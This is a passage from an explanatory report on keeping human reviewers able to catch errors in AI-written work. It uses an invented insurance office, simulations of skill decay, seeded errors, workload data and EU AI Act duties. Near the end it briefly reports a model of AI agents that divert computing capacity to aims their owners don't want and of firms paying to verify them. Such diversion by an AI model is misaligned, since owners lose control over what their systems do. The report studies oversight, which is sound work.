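| Weak (d′² of 2.25) | 68% | 76% | About 7.5 points |
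| Strong (d′² of 16) | 99.6% | 99.7% | About 0.1 points |

The training costs the same in each case, but with the strong checker it helps people catch only about one more error in every 800. An organisation that expects the checker to keep working will therefore probably not pay for the training.

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. In this simulation, people lose 15 percent of their trained skill each period. Each organisation has a working checker for a long time and then loses it. The figures below are all simulated, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

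| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Trained skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught one period later | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
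| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

Replacing the weakest checker with the strongest raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0 to 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. The organisation with the strongest checker has given up routine practice and kept only a little training, because the first units of training are cheaper. It recovers fairly quickly, partly because new training in the simulation takes effect in the next period.

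An organisation that lets the skill go can still miss fewer errors overall. In the simulation, the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, in interruptions that last about eight periods on average. Over the whole history, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. During interruptions, the organisation with the strongest checker misses more, at 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent.

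An organisation that must meet a minimum standard every month cannot accept this, though one that cares only about its average result might. Suppose the standard is to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker is missing. With the weakest and middle checkers, meeting it adds nothing to the organisation's costs, because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the strongest checker, the organisation must keep extra skill, which raises its costs by about 15 percent, but the total is still about a third lower than with the middle checker.

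The value of human checking skill depends on how long interruptions last as well as how often they happen. If an interruption were equally likely in every period, regardless of what had happened before, a first unit of skill would always be worth 2.46 in the paper's cost units. When interruptions are long, that unit is worth 4.38 once an interruption has begun but only 1.98 while the checker works. An office that decides by expected cost therefore has the least reason to train while the checker works, which is when it still has time to prepare.

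### Calculating a reserve

An office with a minimum standard needs more skill than the standard requires on the day its checker fails, because reviewers go on losing skill until new training takes effect. Gan and Gan give a formula for how much more:

starting skill = required skill ÷ (surviving share)^(periods until training counts − 1)

In the paper's example, people lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and training only starts to help four periods after the interruption begins. The organisation therefore has to make four rounds of decisions with the skill it already has. If it starts with the required skill of 1, it has 0.9 in the second round, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. To have 1 left in the fourth round, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372.

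Suppose the insurance office wants its reviewers to catch 80 percent of omissions without the judge, with 5 percent false alarms. If a period is a month and the office borrows the paper's loss rate, delay and baseline, the calculation has three steps:

1. The standard matches the invented reviewer's d′ of 2.49, which gives a d′ squared of 6.18.
2. Subtracting the baseline of 0.25 leaves a required trained skill of 5.93.
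3. Multiplying by 1.372 gives a starting skill of about 8.1.

With that much skill, the reviewers would catch about 89 percent of omissions on the first day without the judge.

| Month of the interruption | Omissions caught if the office starts at the standard | Omissions caught if it starts with the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 89% |
| Second | 76% | 87% |
| Third | 73% | 83% |
| Fourth | 69% | 80% |

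The hypothetical reviewer, who catches exactly 80 percent, therefore meets the standard today but has no reserve. The office can keep a smaller reserve if it already has trainees who will qualify during the interruption, or if checking by hand during that time keeps the reviewers in practice, an effect the formula leaves out.

The office should replace the numbers taken from elsewhere with its own. It can estimate the delay from how long earlier trainees took to become competent, and the baseline by testing people who have never learned to review claims. The loss rate is much harder to estimate.

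### Testing the assumptions

The argument that better checkers reduce skill assumes that evidence from people and evidence from the checker add together. If skilled reviewers get more out of the judge's reasons than novices do, a better judge could make skill more valuable. The office can test for this by comparing its reviewers' performance with and without the judge. If the judge raises d′ squared more for the best reviewers than for the weakest, the argument may not apply.

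The argument can also fail when the false-alarm limit is very strict, below about 2.3 percent. Under such a limit, if people and the checker together catch fewer than half of the errors, improving one can make improving the other more valuable. The reserve calculation avoids both problems because it covers a period when the checker contributes nothing.

A second assumption is that the office knows which errors to expect. Suppose the judge fails because it cannot interpret new home battery policies. The reviewers have little experience with those policies either, so a good score on flood and theft claims would overstate how many battery exclusions they will catch. Tests of unaided skill should therefore use the kinds of cases reviewers would face during an interruption. The same event can also remove the check and cause more errors. For example, a software update could disable the judge and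 give the working model last year's policies.

The calculation starts when someone notices that the judge has failed. If the judge still returns verdicts but no longer detects certain omissions, the reviewers may keep trusting it for months unless the office regularly compares its verdicts with human labels.

The assumption of steady decay has the weakest support. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) fits a curve to a meta-analysis of 53 studies of unused skills. On that curve, people lose half of what they will eventually lose within about 48 days for cognitive skills and about 106 days for physical ones. If the reviewers' trained skill halved every 48 days, they would lose about 35 percent of it in a 30-day month, and the multiplier would rise from 1.372 to 3.7. They would then have to catch 99.9 percent of omissions on the first day, which is hardly realistic. The real loss would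 probably be smaller, since the fitted curve levels off and reviewers seldom stop checking altogether. Still, a reserve of skill may be impractical if skill fades fast and training is slow.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimates loss rates in four fields and finds that they differ by a factor of about 25. The individual estimates are weak evidence, because each comes from a single point in time and one comes from the disputed colonoscopy study. Still, the paper gives the office no reason to expect a rate from another field to fit its own reviewers.

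The office will need many months to measure how quickly its own staff lose checking skill, because a 10 percent loss is too small for one pair of tests to detect. It also needs to record how much unaided checking each person did between tests. Otherwise, it won't know whether a stable score means that the skill lasts without practice or that the person kept practising.

### Other ways to get through an interruption

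The office can also meet its standard with less human skill. The table uses the same loss rate, delay and baseline as before.

| Response to losing the judge | Trained skill needed at the start | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers work alone to the usual standard | 8.1 | Costly practice beforehand |
| Outside reviewers arrive in the second month after the first | 6.6 | The office needs an agreement in advance |
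| A backup judge takes over that can catch 50 percent of omissions alone | 4.4 | Its errors may overlap with the reviewers' |
| Reviewers accept 20 percent false alarms instead of 5 | 3.5 | 291 more needless flags a month |
| The office stops processing claims | 0 | Customers wait |

In this calculation, the outside reviewers start after two periods, so the office's staff must cover only two rounds of decisions. The backup judge could be the frozen one that the office runs on its own computers, but it helps only if whatever stopped the main judge has not affected it too. If both judges compare summaries with the same policy database, an error in the database will mislead both, and probably the reviewers as well.

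Accepting more false alarms is the quickest response, because reviewers can lower their threshold for flagging claims the same day. In the simulation by Gan and Gan, raising the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increases detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5 to 50.6 percent for the organisation with the strongest checker, and from 50.0 to 78.9 percent for the one with the middle checker. But someone has to deal with the extra flags, and if the office has no time for that, the flagged claims will wait anyway.

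The office can safely delay some claims, but delaying others would cause harm. It could hold back large claims under complicated policies and continue to pay small, simple ones. A family whose house has flooded cannot wait four months for new reviewers to finish training, so the office should decide beforehand which claims it will check first.

### If people matter only when the AI fails

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) reach a different conclusion about better AI in *Managing the Human Fallback*. In their model, the AI does the work and a worker takes over when it fails. Because the AI is better than the worker, keeping the worker involved lowers output now, but it maintains skill the firm may need later.

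The model separates the AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). In the simplest version, with a single employer, expecting a more capable AI in the future does not change how much the firm involves its workers today, because their skill will affect output only when the AI is off and its capability is irrelevant. If the firm expects a more reliable AI, it involves workers less today because it expects to need them less often.

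In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, a better checker can reduce human skill even if it fails as often as before, because people also help find errors while it is working. Which model fits the insurance office depends on what its reviewers normally do. If they read every summary alongside the judge's score, a more accurate judge makes their skill less useful day to day. If they read summaries only when the judge is unavailable, the judge's accuracy matters less than how often it breaks down.

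More reliable AI also makes human skill harder to maintain. In the model by Singh and colleagues, people learn partly by working alone when the AI fails. In the paper's numerical example, a worker needs to take part in about 57 percent of the work to maintain their skill if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, and 92 percent if it fails only 5 percent of the time. The example's learning and loss rates are illustrative, and the result depends on how the paper assumes people learn, but an office with a very reliable AI judge could face the same difficulty.

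The firm in this model involves its least skilled workers most because they learn the most from each hour, and it aims for adequate skill rather than the highest possible. In the insurance office, the newest reviewer would get priority over the expert for unaided cases. The pattern can reverse when workers can change employers, because firms then use skill-building work to attract more skilled workers.

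### Practice rules in nuclear power and aviation

Some industries do not leave practice to each employer's judgement. US rules for reactor operators, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, combine four requirements:

- **Regular work.** An operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter.
- **Supervised return.** An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before working independently again.
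- **Tests.** Every operator takes an operating test each year and a written examination as part of a training programme that lasts no more than two years.
- **Rare events.** Operators must practise certain emergencies every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years. They can use a simulator.

eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. They can use a simulator of a sufficient standard. A pilot who misses the requirement must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as proficient.

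These minimums do not show how much skill a given amount of practice preserves. *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guide to recommended practice from the US airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. But it advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that their results may not reflect their skill in other situations. It recommends adding unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual automatic guidance.

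When people are only encouraged to practice a skill, it is hard to tell whether they do. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2016) reported that the FAA had urged airlines in 2013 to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later, the agency still did not know whether they had, and it had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring, the part of a pilot's job most like checking AI-assisted work.

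Gan and Gan suggest that checking teams borrow three elements of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set the minimum by the number of errors people need to catch rather than by hours. The insurance office might start by having each reviewer check 40 summaries a month without seeing the judge's verdict, and test everyone twice a year. If scores fell, the office would raise the monthly number. A reviewer who failed the test would work with a colleague who rechecked every summary until the reviewer passed a new test.

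### Seeded errors

Both the practice and the tests need faulty summaries, and a good model may produce too few of them. The office can make its own by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors:

1. Two people check a real summary against the policy and correct anything wrong.
2. One of them removes a relevant exclusion and smooths the text so that no gap shows.
3. The office puts the altered summary into a reviewer's ordinary work and keeps a private record of the change.
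4. Once the reviewer has decided, the office reveals the omission and restores the correct version before any claims handler can use it.
5. The office also counts how many verified, unaltered summaries the reviewer flags, so that it can calculate d′.

Seeded errors may improve checking as well as measure it, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. As a model omits fewer exclusions, its reviewers could become more likely to miss the omissions that remain.

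Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting extra targets helps people find the other targets. In one of their four experiments, 81 students looked for a T or an O among 12 similar shapes. One round had 150 screens, 30 of them with a target. Another round had the same mix plus 50 screens with planted targets. On the ordinary screens, students found 68.7 percent of the targets in the round without planted targets and 74.4 percent in the round with them. False alarms stayed below 2 percent.

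Detection improved mainly for the letter the researchers planted most often. It rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent for the letter that appeared on 80 percent of the planted screens, but only from 66.9 to 69.9 percent for the other letter, an increase that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the frequently planted letter, which may explain the difference. If the office planted only flood omissions, its reviewers might get better at finding those but not at finding missing empty-home exclusions.

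About half of the 81 students also learned, after each screen with a planted target, where the target had been. They found 75.1 percent of targets overall, compared with 68.0 percent for students without feedback. But the difference was not reliably larger in the round with planted targets, so the two groups may have differed in ability. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because it ensures that people see the targets they missed.

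Finding a letter on a screen is much simpler than noticing that an exclusion is missing. Planting also doubled the share of screens with a target, from 20 to 40 percent. To double its own rate of faulty summaries, from 3 to 6 percent, the office would have to plant about 64 a month, slightly more than the number of real omissions. The experiments don't show whether a smaller number would help, or whether the benefit would last after the planting stopped.

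### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports use the same idea in threat image projection, software that adds a fictitious gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. As Becker and colleagues describe it, a screener who spots the item learns immediately that it was fictitious. A screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

Airport security screening is the closest example of seeded errors in a real checking job. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the system works now, because the authorities treat the performance data as sensitive security information.

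The planted items also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that some projected images contain visible flaws or implausible situations, which could make the system less effective. A screener might learn to recognise the flaws instead of the weapons. In the insurance office, a summary that jumps from "first" to "third" would give away the deletion. The office could check for this by showing reviewers the altered summaries without the policies. If reviewers can pick out the planted errors from the text alone, the errors are too obvious.

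### A routine for one person

Someone who works alone has no colleague to plant errors or run tests. The freelancer who uses a model to summarise contracts can still practise and keep a rough record of missed errors:

1. Before opening each AI summary, the freelancer skims the contract and writes down the terms that seem most important, such as the termination date and the limit on liability.
2. Each month, the freelancer picks three of about 30 contracts with a random number generator, reads them in full, and compares every clause with the AI's summary and with the notes.
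3. The freelancer logs every important term that was missing, with one column for the AI's omissions and another for the freelancer's own.

There is little evidence that answering first preserves skill. Singh and colleagues list it among the methods institutions use to keep people involved, and mention that Shell has early-career employees frame a problem before they use AI, but they report no measured effect. In the trial that Trattner describes, people who committed to a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict did no better when they later judged claims without AI. A better reason to answer first is to get an independent answer. Once the freelancer has read the summary, nobody can tell which terms they would have found alone.

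A random sample can catch fluent summaries that leave something out, which the freelancer would miss by checking only those that look suspicious. Three contracts a month make 36 a year, and even if all 36 summaries are correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 8 percent, so the sample is more useful as practice than as proof that the AI is reliable. The evidence that such practice helps is indirect and comes mainly from the studies in which pilots who had recently flown by hand did better.

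The log gives the freelancer feedback that ordinary work often lacks. If the AI's omissions increase, the freelancer should save the affected contracts as test cases and find out whether the model has changed. If the freelancer's own omissions increase over several months, they should summarise more contracts without AI.

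## Who does the checking and who pays for it

Skilled reviewers also need time. At six minutes each, the insurance office's 2,000 monthly summaries take 200 hours to check. Suppose the office starts using the model for twice as many claims but adds no reviewing hours. It now has 4,000 summaries a month, 120 of them faulty, and time to check half. The reviewers still catch 48 faulty summaries, but 72 get through instead of 12, because 60 are among the summaries nobody reads. A test of the reviewers' skill would not reveal the problem, since they still catch 80 percent of the faulty summaries they check.

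### Ways to use limited reviewing time

| Response | Summaries checked | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a random half | 2,000 | 48 | 72 | 97 |
| Check everything for three minutes each | 4,000 | 67 | 53 | 194 |
| Check the half that looks riskiest | 2,000 | 77 | 43 | 95 |
| Let the model write only 2,000 | 2,000 | 48 | 12 | 97 |
| Pay for another 200 hours | 4,000 | 96 | 24 | 194 |

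The figures for three-minute checks assume, as Gan and Gan's model does, that each inspection step adds the same amount of evidence. Under that assumption, halving the steps lowers the reviewers' hit rate from 80 to about 56 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Real reviewing may not work this way. For example, a reviewer who needs four minutes to find the relevant clauses in the policy will learn almost nothing in three. Full checks of a random half of the work would catch about 40 percent of all errors, so quick checks of everything catch more only if their hit rate is above 40 percent.

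Quick checks also produce twice as many needless flags. If each flag, right or wrong, takes another ten minutes to settle, the office needs about 19 more hours than it would after checking a random half.

The figures for risk sorting assume that the riskier half contains 80 percent of the faulty summaries. The office could rank summaries by the size of the claim, the age of the policy or an AI judge's score. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that generate and test discoveries, includes a result that applies here. The best division of effort between producing and checking depends on how well the ranking separates good candidates from bad.

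A ranking can also go out of date. If home battery claims are small, they may all fall in the low-risk half, which nobody reads. The office can guard against this by checking 100 random summaries from that half each month in place of 100 from the high-risk half. This would reduce the number of errors caught by at most about three a month. At first the reviewers would find about one error in the sample, so a rise to four or five would soon stand out.

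Limiting the model's output is the only response in the table that keeps misses at 12 without more reviewing time, but clerks must then write the other 2,000 summaries by hand or customers must wait. If the office lets the model write everything and still requires a full check, the checking queue grows by 2,000 summaries a month. After three months, a new summary would wait three months to be checked.

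### Evidence on workload

Academic conferences publish counts of the work and the people who check it. Gan and Gan collected these counts for ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences.

| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 | NeurIPS 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | 15,671 | 21,575 |
| Listed reviewers | 8,950 | 18,325 | 13,640 | 20,518 |
| Listed area chairs | 624 | 823 | 1,393 | 1,663 |
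| Submissions per area chair | 11.6 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

At both conferences, the number of submissions per listed reviewer fell while the number per area chair rose. ICLR had begun to require submitting authors to help review, so the people creating the work did some of the checking. The rule did not cover area chairs, and ICLR would have needed about 174 more of them in 2025 to keep their average load at 11.6 submissions.

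These counts don't show how many hours anyone worked, how well the new reviewers could judge a paper, or how much of the growth in submissions came from AI.

Research on office work suggests that AI can quickly increase the amount of work to be checked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) cites a study by Ju and Aral in which AI assistance raised output per worker by 50 percent. If the insurance office's output rose by that much, 200 hours of checking would cover two thirds of it.

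Surveys are less useful for measuring how much checking people do. In the US survey by Kelley and colleagues, about three quarters of those who answered the question said they checked AI results at least sometimes, but someone who checks one summary in fifty could truthfully give the same answer.

### Why checking might become the bottleneck

Catalini and colleagues argue that checking will limit how much value the economy gets from AI. Their argument has five premises:

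1. **Production gets cheaper with computing power.** In their model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. Doubling computing power therefore halves the cost.
2. **Checking depends on people.** The cost of a check is the checker's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for the truth to emerge and divided by the checker's experience. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad bet.
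3. **Experience comes from doing the work.** Routine work and deliberate practice add to experience, and a fixed share of it fades in each period.
4. **AI takes over the routine work.** Junior staff then have fewer chances to become experienced checkers.
5. **Firms will use unchecked output.** They do so when AI costs less than a worker, a check costs more than they will pay, and other people bear much of the harm.

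Suppose staff lose a tenth of their experience each year, and doubling someone's experience halves the time they need for a check. If staff spend 40 percent of their time on routine work and 10 percent on practice, their experience settles at 5 units (0.5 ÷ 0.1). If AI cuts routine work to 10 percent, their experience settles at 2 units (0.2 ÷ 0.1), and the same check costs 2.5 times as much at the same wage. Hiring more experienced people may not lower the cost, because their wages can rise faster than their speed. If twice the experience commands 2.8 times the wage, a check costs 1.4 times as much.

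The paper does not estimate these quantities from data. For the fourth premise, it cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, that "the ladder is breaking". But the decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to replace work, while employment was stable or growing where AI mainly supported people's judgement. The figures also measure employment rather than people's skill at checking work.

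The second premise fits some kinds of work better than others. The insurance reviewer can compare a summary with the policy immediately, even if it would take months to discover a wrong payment. The delay matters more for a strategy memo, whose quality may stay unknown for years.

### Could cheaper automated checks remove the bottleneck?

One objection is that software can do more of the checking. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how companies will buy and combine AI services, concedes that if checking is hard only because nobody has invested in the tools, it should get easier as the tools improve. In an extreme case, software checked every line of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

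Catalini and colleagues accept that some fields, such as mathematical proof, have cheap and reliable checks. But their model counts as production any check that a machine can carry out by a fixed measure, such as a software test. Human checking is therefore partly a bottleneck by definition, because it covers whatever machines cannot yet measure. The practical dispute is over how much work that leaves for people, which they do not estimate.

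An AI judge costs little, so a firm that relies on one will appear to check more of its output. But if the judge shares the working model's blind spots, it will approve many of that model's mistakes and give the firm false confidence. The paper represents this with a penalty for correlated errors, which it assumes to be large.

The insurance office can test this claim against its own figures. A judge that reads all 4,000 summaries and catches 70 percent of omissions misses 36, half as many as reviewers who can read only a random half of the summaries. The judge would be an improvement even though it makes more mistakes per summary it reads than a person does. At a 25 percent hit rate, close to that of the best procedure Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes, it would miss 90. If the managers think it catches 95 percent, they have false confidence, because they expect 6 missed omissions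 and get 36 or 90. Measuring the hit rate on human-labelled cases would correct their estimate, but it requires some of the human time that the judge was supposed to save.

Catalini and colleagues also propose simulated practice as a possible remedy for the loss of junior work. It could include the seeded errors described earlier. They see a limit to this approach, because AI can also learn any task that people can simulate perfectly. The office seems far from that limit. Its reviewers need practice finding known kinds of omission, and they can get it by checking real policies with a sentence removed.

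### When checking stops being worthwhile

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to give a task to AI and how thoroughly to check the result. A worker who delegates spends time using the AI, checking the result, and redoing the work when the check finds an error.

Suppose a clerk can write a claim summary alone in 30 minutes. Using the model takes one minute, and checking the result takes six. If 3 percent of the model's summaries contain a real error and checking catches 80 percent of those, rewriting the 2.4 percent that are caught adds about 0.7 minutes per summary on average. Delegating takes about 7.7 minutes with a check and one minute without.

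The extra 6.7 minutes are worthwhile for the clerk only if a missed error would take them more than 280 minutes in complaints and repairs (6.72 ÷ 0.024). If a better model lowers the error rate from 3 to 1 percent, that threshold rises to 780 minutes. A clerk who expects to spend 400 minutes dealing with a missed error would therefore check every summary from the old model and none from the new one. The paper finds a similar abrupt switch, where a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI turns checked delegation into unchecked delegation.

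The choice also depends on who bears the harm from an error. Suppose each missed exclusion wastes a total of 600 minutes across everyone involved. Checking the old model's summaries then saves time overall. But an office that bears 30 percent of the harm loses only 180 minutes per missed exclusion, so it saves its own time by skipping the check.

The same incentive affects skill in Gan and Gan's simulation, which uses invented costs. With the middle-quality checker, an organisation keeps a trained skill of 2.46 if it bears all the harm from missed errors, but only 0.57 if it bears 30 percent. When the checker first fails, the first organisation catches 50 percent of errors and the second 23 percent. An organisation that bears less than 3.4 percent of the harm never pays for practice or training.

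### Costs that fall on recipients

The people harmed by unchecked AI work often have to check it too. *AI Debt* (2026) describes how judges, teachers, reviewers, clients and colleagues must correct or reject such work. The paper compares this with technical debt, the future repair work that programmers create when they take shortcuts. AI debt likewise has a principal and an interest rate, but the person who takes it on is often not the one who has to do the repairs.

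In the insurance office, the principal of the debt might be the six-minute check that the drafting team skipped, and the interest is the extra work that builds up as people rely on the summary. A missing exclusion takes minutes to correct if someone catches it before a claims handler reads the summary, but may take days once the office has promised to pay.

Several people may also have to repeat the same check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author organises an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning. If a handler, a manager and an auditor each take 6 minutes to check a summary, they spend 18 minutes in total, while the drafting team saved only 6. They will probably need longer if they don't have the policy open.

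Leaving the checking to recipients can sometimes save time. If people rely on only one summary in ten, and three people check each of those, they spend 60 hours a month instead of the 200 needed to check every summary at the start. But this works only if recipients know that nobody has checked the summary. *AI Debt* recommends rules for what counts as finished work, automated tests of citations, registers of unresolved problems and rights for recipients. The office could start by marking each summary as checked or unchecked.

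### Making the sender pay

Penalties can shift the work of checking back to the sender. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because the penalties for not checking are severe. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented, and a federal court in Pennsylvania has required lawyers to certify their use of AI. This is good evidence that courts have made it riskier not to check, but weaker evidence of how many lawyers now check. The paper also cites medicine, where physicians still review AI-written documents because patients' safety is at stake. However, the experiments on omissions in clinical notes showed that reviewers can miss most errors.

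Catalini and colleagues expect liability to create a market in which companies sell AI work with a promise to pay if it is wrong. These companies would have a reason to check the work because they would pay for mistakes. They warn that only a few firms may have enough capital and expertise to make such promises. Liability also works poorly when harm is spread thinly or appears years later, since few people will trace it back to the company that sold the work.

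If every firm spends more on checking, the benefit may be smaller than any one firm would expect. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents use some of their computing capacity for tasks the owners don't want. Firms can pay for verification that makes this less attractive to the agents. When all firms pay for it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the improvement. In the model, people are better off if firms together move a small amount of spending from AI capacity to verification. This is only a loose guide for the insurance office, because the model concerns agents with their own aims rather than ordinary mistakes, but the office faces a similar choice between spending its next pound on more summaries or on more checking.

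### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk AI systems between their providers and the organisations that deploy them. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

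Neither duty applies yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that postponed them came into force six days earlier. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support staff in developing AI literacy | Already applies |
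| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says that the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. It also weakened the literacy duty. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support its development. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not summaries of home insurance claims, so the office in the example would probably have only the literacy duty.

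Even for high-risk systems, the two articles largely leave open how much checking is required. They set no hit rate, no limit on false alarms and no minimum time per case. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also doesn't specify how organisations should verify that overseers remain competent for periods when an automated component is unavailable. Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which recognises people from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

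The division of duties creates another gap. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. A provider can warn reviewers not to trust its system too much, but the deployer decides how much time they have for each case.

An organisation can set the missing numbers itself. The insurance office might require its reviewers to catch 80 percent of omissions with no more than 5 percent false alarms, and allow them at least six minutes for each full check. It could also stop the model from drafting new summaries whenever more than a week's work is waiting for review.

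## Whether owning the checks makes up for relying on a provider

The insurance office can decide how many omissions its reviewers must catch and how long they get for each summary, but the provider decides when to update the model, what to charge for it and when to retire it. A government can also force the provider to withdraw the model, as the United States did in June 2026. The office's own checks protect it from some of these events better than others, and how well they protect it depends on which parts of the checks it owns.

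### What it means to own a check

A check is locally owned if the user controls everything needed to run it and act on the result.

| What the office needs | Owned | Rented |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and cases | Labelled claims and written rules on the office's own computers | A vendor's test suite that the office can use but not read or copy |
| Skilled people | Staff who can find omissions without AI | A contractor's reviewers, who leave when the contract ends |
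| Records | Saved summaries, scores and version names | Results that exist only in a provider's dashboard |
| Means to run the checks | A counting program or a stored AI judge | A hosted AI judge |
| The right to test and refuse | Staff can hold back a new version until it passes | Updates arrive automatically and go straight into use |

For most checks, an office owns some of the parts and rents the rest. Suppose the office scores its 400 private cases with a hosted judge. If the provider retires the judge, the office still has the cases and the expected answers, and its reviewers can mark 400 new summaries by hand in 40 hours, at six minutes each. If the office lost the cases and kept the judge, it would have nothing to mark the summaries against, and two people would have to label hundreds of claims again. An office that can own only some of the parts should therefore start with the cases.

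A hosted judge also makes private cases less private. The judge needs the expected answer to check a summary against it, so the office has to send that answer to the company that runs the judge. That company may keep it for a while. For example, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If the judge and the working model come from different companies, at least the working model's provider never receives the answers.

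Reviewers' right to refuse a version of the model depends on the office's own rules as well as its contract. If managers have promised that every claim will go through the model, reviewers can't hold back a bad version even when the contract allows it.

### The argument for owning checks

The case that owned checks make up for relying on a provider has four premises:

1. Much of the harm from this dependence comes from errors and changes that users do not notice.
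2. Owned checks reveal enough of these errors and changes.
3. Users can act on what they learn.
4. The checks keep working when the provider changes the model or stops offering it.

### Unnoticed changes and visible losses

A critic of the first premise could reply that the worst harm occurs when a provider withdraws a model. Customers notice this at once, and a test set can't restore their access to the model.

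If the invented office checks nothing, a silent change to its model can waste more time than losing the model for 18 days. During an 18-day interruption, clerks have to write about 1,200 summaries by hand. Each takes 29 minutes longer than it would with the model, which adds 580 hours of work. Now suppose the model stays available, but a silent change raises its omission rate from 3 to 5 percent. That adds 40 faulty summaries a month. If each wastes 10 hours across everyone involved, the office loses 400 hours a month. After about six weeks, the total exceeds the time lost to the interruption, and the problem could continue for a year.

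A reviewer who catches 80 percent of omissions would reduce the time lost to the silent change from 400 hours a month to about 96, including the time to rewrite the faulty summaries, but could not shorten the interruption. The first premise is therefore reasonable for an office that can tolerate an occasional gap in service. It is much weaker for an emergency helpline, where an hour without the system could do more harm than a year of small errors.

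### What owned checks can detect

Users' checks may also include too few cases to reveal much. On the office's 400 test cases, the rise in omissions from 3 to 5 percent might mean that 16 cases newly fail and 8 newly pass. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 15 percent of the time. Even Anthropic, with far more tests, took weeks to find all the causes of Claude Code's decline.

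But the reviewer's daily work gives the office a larger source of evidence. If the reviewer reads all 2,000 summaries and logs every omission, the log will contain about 48 omissions in a normal month and about 80 after the change. Chance usually moves the monthly count by only about 7, so the increase would stand out. The office can't tell from the log alone whether the model or the mix of claims has changed, but it can then run the test set to find out.

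Neither check reveals a kind of error that nobody has thought to look for, so the office can rely on the second premise only for large changes in known kinds of error.

### Acting on a bad result

An office that knows its model has become worse may still be unable to leave its provider. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, lists the work that changing cloud providers can require. Programmers may have to rewrite applications, move large datasets, replace login and monitoring services, and rebuild customised models, and staff must learn the new system.

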